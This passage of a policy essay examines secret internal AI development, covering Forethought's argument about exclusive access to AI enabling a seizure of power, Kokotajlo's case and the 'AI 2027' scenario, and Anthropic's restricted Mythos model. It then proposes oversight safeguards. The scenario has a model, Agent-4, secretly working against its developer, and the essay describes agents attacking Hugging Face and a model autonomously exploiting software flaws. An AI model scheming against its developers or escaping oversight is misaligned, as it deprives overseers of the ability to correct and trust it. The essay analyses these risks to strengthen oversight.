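The argument is weakest where it moves from superior AI to control of a country, because a chief executive whose AI is a brilliant strategist still has no soldiers. Forethought fills this gap by assuming, for example, that armies rely on autonomous weapons or that automated factories could make weapons without human workers. It also accepts that a single government project could reduce racing and protect the weights better, but advises against one unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

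### Kokotajlo's case and the "AI 2027" scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. He defines AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects the owners of the first AGI to keep it secret for months because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down.

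Kokotajlo's first worry is that the people in charge will make mistakes. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide what to do. He recalls that some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, and decided after some calculations that it wouldn't. He expects equally serious arguments inside an AGI project, relying more on guesswork and less on calculation. Even if the small group got everything right, it would hold unprecedented power.

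He also explains why the White House would probably be told. If the president knew nothing, an employee who spoke out might persuade him to close the project, whereas a president who was already involved would be more likely to see that employee as a traitor. A secret project can therefore have a government overseer who helps keep the other overseers out, as Roosevelt's officials kept most of Congress from learning about the bomb.

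Kokotajlo used to believe that openness would make the race worse. He changed his mind because he now thinks that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China will find out anyway. A state with a large intelligence service plausibly would, but a smaller company or a terrorist group may have no spies inside the project and could learn something useful from publication. He accepts that openness carries risks of this kind, but thinks executives and officials will exaggerate them.

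*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turns these ideas into a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of the company's research on methods. Only the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen officials and many Chinese spies know what the model can do, and China steals it the next month.

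The government then demands security clearances for everyone who works on the models. The company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners and people with suspect political views. It does the same to employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might blow the whistle. One spy remains at the company. OpenBrain also tells Britain's AI Security Institute nothing. It had promised to share its models with the institute before deployment, but had defined deployment as release outside the company.

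By September, researchers suspect that a later model, Agent-4, is working against the company. They write a memo, somebody leaks it to the *New York Times*, and Congress issues subpoenas. Only after that, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which hears the researchers' case for stopping all use of Agent-4. The committee has formal authority over the system, but almost none of its members can have had time to understand it. They have to choose quickly between slowing down and going on, because China is two months behind.

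### When there are no employees left to ask

OpenAI's directors learned about the early release in India from an employee who took one of them aside. Much of their evidence against Sam Altman came from his chief technology officer, and employees told journalists about the German wiki. It wasn't these people's job to inform overseers. They knew about the problems through other work the company needed them to do, and the company couldn't easily stop them from talking.

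An AI system that took over the same work would come across the same problems, but it would normally report them only to the people its developer had chosen. The company could then keep a secret without persuading, frightening or dismissing anyone.

Overseers are more likely to hear about a serious problem when more people know about it. As a rough illustration, suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of telling an overseer in any given month, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one of them speaks up that month is 98% if 400 people know, 33% if 40 know, and about 5% if five know. The 98% is probably too high, because real employees influence one another and a frightened workforce might stay silent together. The 5% may also be too high if the project chose those five people for their loyalty.

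AI workers could also make oversight easier because they leave detailed records. METR and Redwood Research could study the attack on Hugging Face using about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and an investigation of human employees would have nothing comparable. Forethought suggests setting up AI systems to alert independent parties when somebody asks for help with a coup. In *AI 2027*, an older model is the first to detect signs of Agent-4's disloyalty, but human researchers have to write the memo, and a human leaks it.

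Records and alerts can replace human informants only if somebody outside the project has a right to see them. The developer trains the AI, stores the transcripts and decides where alerts go. If the developer can change all of this on its own, the overseer is no better off. An overseer could test the arrangement by sending the AI a forbidden request and checking whether the alert arrives.

### Claude Mythos: restricted but not secret

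In 2026 Anthropic withheld a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public but disclosed a great deal about it. On 24 February it gave its staff an early version, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. This was Anthropic's first such review. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help.

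On 7 April Anthropic announced that it wouldn't make the model generally available, but it still published its *System Card* (2026), which has more than 240 pages and is unflattering in parts. Anthropic admitted that late in its testing it had found oversights that could have made it underestimate the model's abilities. It judged the risk from the model acting against its developer's intentions to be very low, but higher than for earlier models. Outside groups, including government organisations, had also tested the model.

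Anthropic cut passages from a separate risk report on Mythos. It let its technical employees read the missing passages and promised to show them to some outside reviewers and ask whether the cuts were appropriate.

Anthropic first gave roughly 50 organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that the company was adding about 150 more organisations. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to the public and gave a stronger version, Mythos 5, to selected partners.

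Mythos is good evidence that a developer can restrict a model without hiding it. Officials can act on the news that a model can break into browsers, but attackers would need the model itself or the details of the flaws. The announcement of Mythos appeared to make the Trump administration rethink its position on AI regulation, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

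But the case depended on a company that was willing to talk. Anthropic's staff used the model for six weeks before the card came out, and the public first learned of it by accident, when a misconfigured website exposed a draft announcement (Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). Anthropic also decided alone which organisations could use the model to defend themselves. A developer that feared new regulation might see the administration's reaction and say less next time.

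### How much of the argument has come true

| Step in the exclusive-access argument | The record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outperforms experts at skills useful for seizing power | Strong evidence for hacking, much weaker for persuasion and political strategy |
| One or very few projects lead | Few, but not one: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still compete closely |
| Leading projects keep their best systems to themselves | Yes, as with Mythos, Anthropic's Model 2 and OpenAI's research prototype |
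| Access narrows to a few leaders | Not so far: many employees still use the internal models, though need-to-know rules have spread |
| Leaders can hide what their systems can do | Partly: California now receives summaries of the risks, but the companies write them |

The third step therefore has the best support, and the fourth has the least, because no public evidence shows an executive using a powerful model that the company's own researchers cannot use. The fifth step is a little weaker than when Forethought wrote, in April 2025, that no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

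Close competition is the best reason to doubt that one project could get far ahead unnoticed. A commenter on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, thought a sudden jump unlikely and expected many companies to be pursuing the same goal. Anthropic itself predicted that abilities like those of Mythos would soon spread to other developers. But competition protects the public only while the competitors stay close. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI makes one company's research on methods 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The two figures measure different things, but the scenario's early numbers no longer seem far-fetched.

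Government officials can also learn about a model before its launch and try to restrict it. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first request of its kind to an American company. However, this applied to the model's release, not to what OpenAI did with it internally. The request also fits Kokotajlo's prediction that the White House would be among the few who know.

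Large projects leak, too. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, a group gained unauthorised access, reportedly through a contractor's systems, and Anthropic said it was investigating. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune (2026) that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. This argument is much weaker for a project that only 30 people know about. Leaks also don't reliably reach overseers. The Manhattan Project's secrets reached Moscow but not most of Congress.

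Finally, much of this is conjecture. *AI 2027* presents itself as one of many possible futures, with much greater uncertainty after 2026. Forethought wrote that the three dangers it described all required AI far more advanced than existed at the time. A detailed story can also make a long chain of guesses seem more likely than it is. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. That would still be alarming for an outcome this bad, but nobody has good evidence for the 80% figure.

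### Keeping spies out and letting overseers in

The two camps agree on limiting what any one person can do alone. Aschenbrenner wanted more than one person to approve running any code, and Forethought wants security that holds even against the most senior executives. No one person should be able to use a version of the model without safeguards, or change how the next model is trained. Forethought proposes to divide the development work between teams, have several people review the code, and log who uses the most powerful models and for what. It would also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that people could later check whether anyone had altered the model.

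These rules are the easiest of the proposals to defend. Exempting the chief executive weakens security as well as oversight, because a spy who takes over his account can reach everything he can. The rules do slow people down, and the chief executive may have the power to cancel them. But at least he couldn't do so secretly if any exemption required the board's consent and an outside body received a copy of the log.

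Forethought also proposes telling several independent groups what the models can do. These groups would include a substantial number of employees, officials in the executive branch, legislators from all the major parties, and expert bodies such as government AI institutes and independent auditors. The auditors would need enough access to confirm that the information was accurate and the redactions were reasonable. A developer might win over one of these groups or withhold information from it, but would struggle to do so with all of them at once, especially if they could compare what they had been told.

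Forethought proposes that each group's access to AI capabilities should depend on how dangerous those capabilities are. Few people would have access to military capabilities, and several government bodies would oversee their use. Defenders of important systems would get hacking tools before anyone else. Help with strategy and other intellectual work would be shared much more widely, because it does less harm when many people have it and gives an unfair advantage when only a few do.

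This answers much of the worry that disclosure would spread dangerous capabilities, since an overseer rarely needs model weights or attack code. It works less well for research ideas, such as the evidence that Anthropic cut from METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research, because the overseer has to see the secret to judge the claim. A few trusted evaluators could read everything and publish only their conclusions, but more than one team should do this so that the public doesn't depend on a single interpretation.

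Clearing overseers to see secret material is a natural solution for a government project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to approve or reject important decisions, such as training a new model. The project would have to report at regular intervals, when it reached a set amount of computing power, and whenever tests found a worrying ability, so the board wouldn't have to know what to ask for. Staff would have protected ways to dissent or to call an emergency halt.

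The seven legislators who knew about the atomic bomb had no adviser to consult and ended up helping to keep the secret from their colleagues. To avoid the same problems, a cleared overseer of an AI project would need technical advisers with the same clearance and permission to talk to the other cleared overseers. Someone other than the project's leaders should decide who gets or loses a clearance. Otherwise the leaders could remove a critic by calling her a security risk, as OpenBrain does with its safety-minded employees in *AI 2027*.

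Kokotajlo wants much more openness. He wants companies to publish the scores of their best internal models once those models reach an agreed level, and to explain publicly why they believe they aren't endangering anyone. Employees could criticise that explanation online without asking permission. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in use inside the company. The AI Futures Project expects this to put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the safety work.

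The Mythos case suggests that companies can publish scores and safety arguments without much harm. Giving 10,000 researchers access is harder to defend, because unauthorised people got into Mythos when Anthropic had approved only about 50 organisations. The researchers would use the model through the company's servers and never hold the weights, so a breach would be less serious than theft of the weights, but still serious for a model that can attack browsers. Starting with a few hundred vetted researchers would be safer, and that is still far more than the few dozen people Kokotajlo expects to be checking a secret project.

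His group has since proposed dealing with the rivalry itself. Its Plan A, described in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, is an arms control deal in which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together, so that neither had to fear the other racing ahead. Each country would need a way to check the other's work. If a developer had to open its records to Chinese inspectors, it would find it hard to justify withholding them from its own directors as too sensitive.
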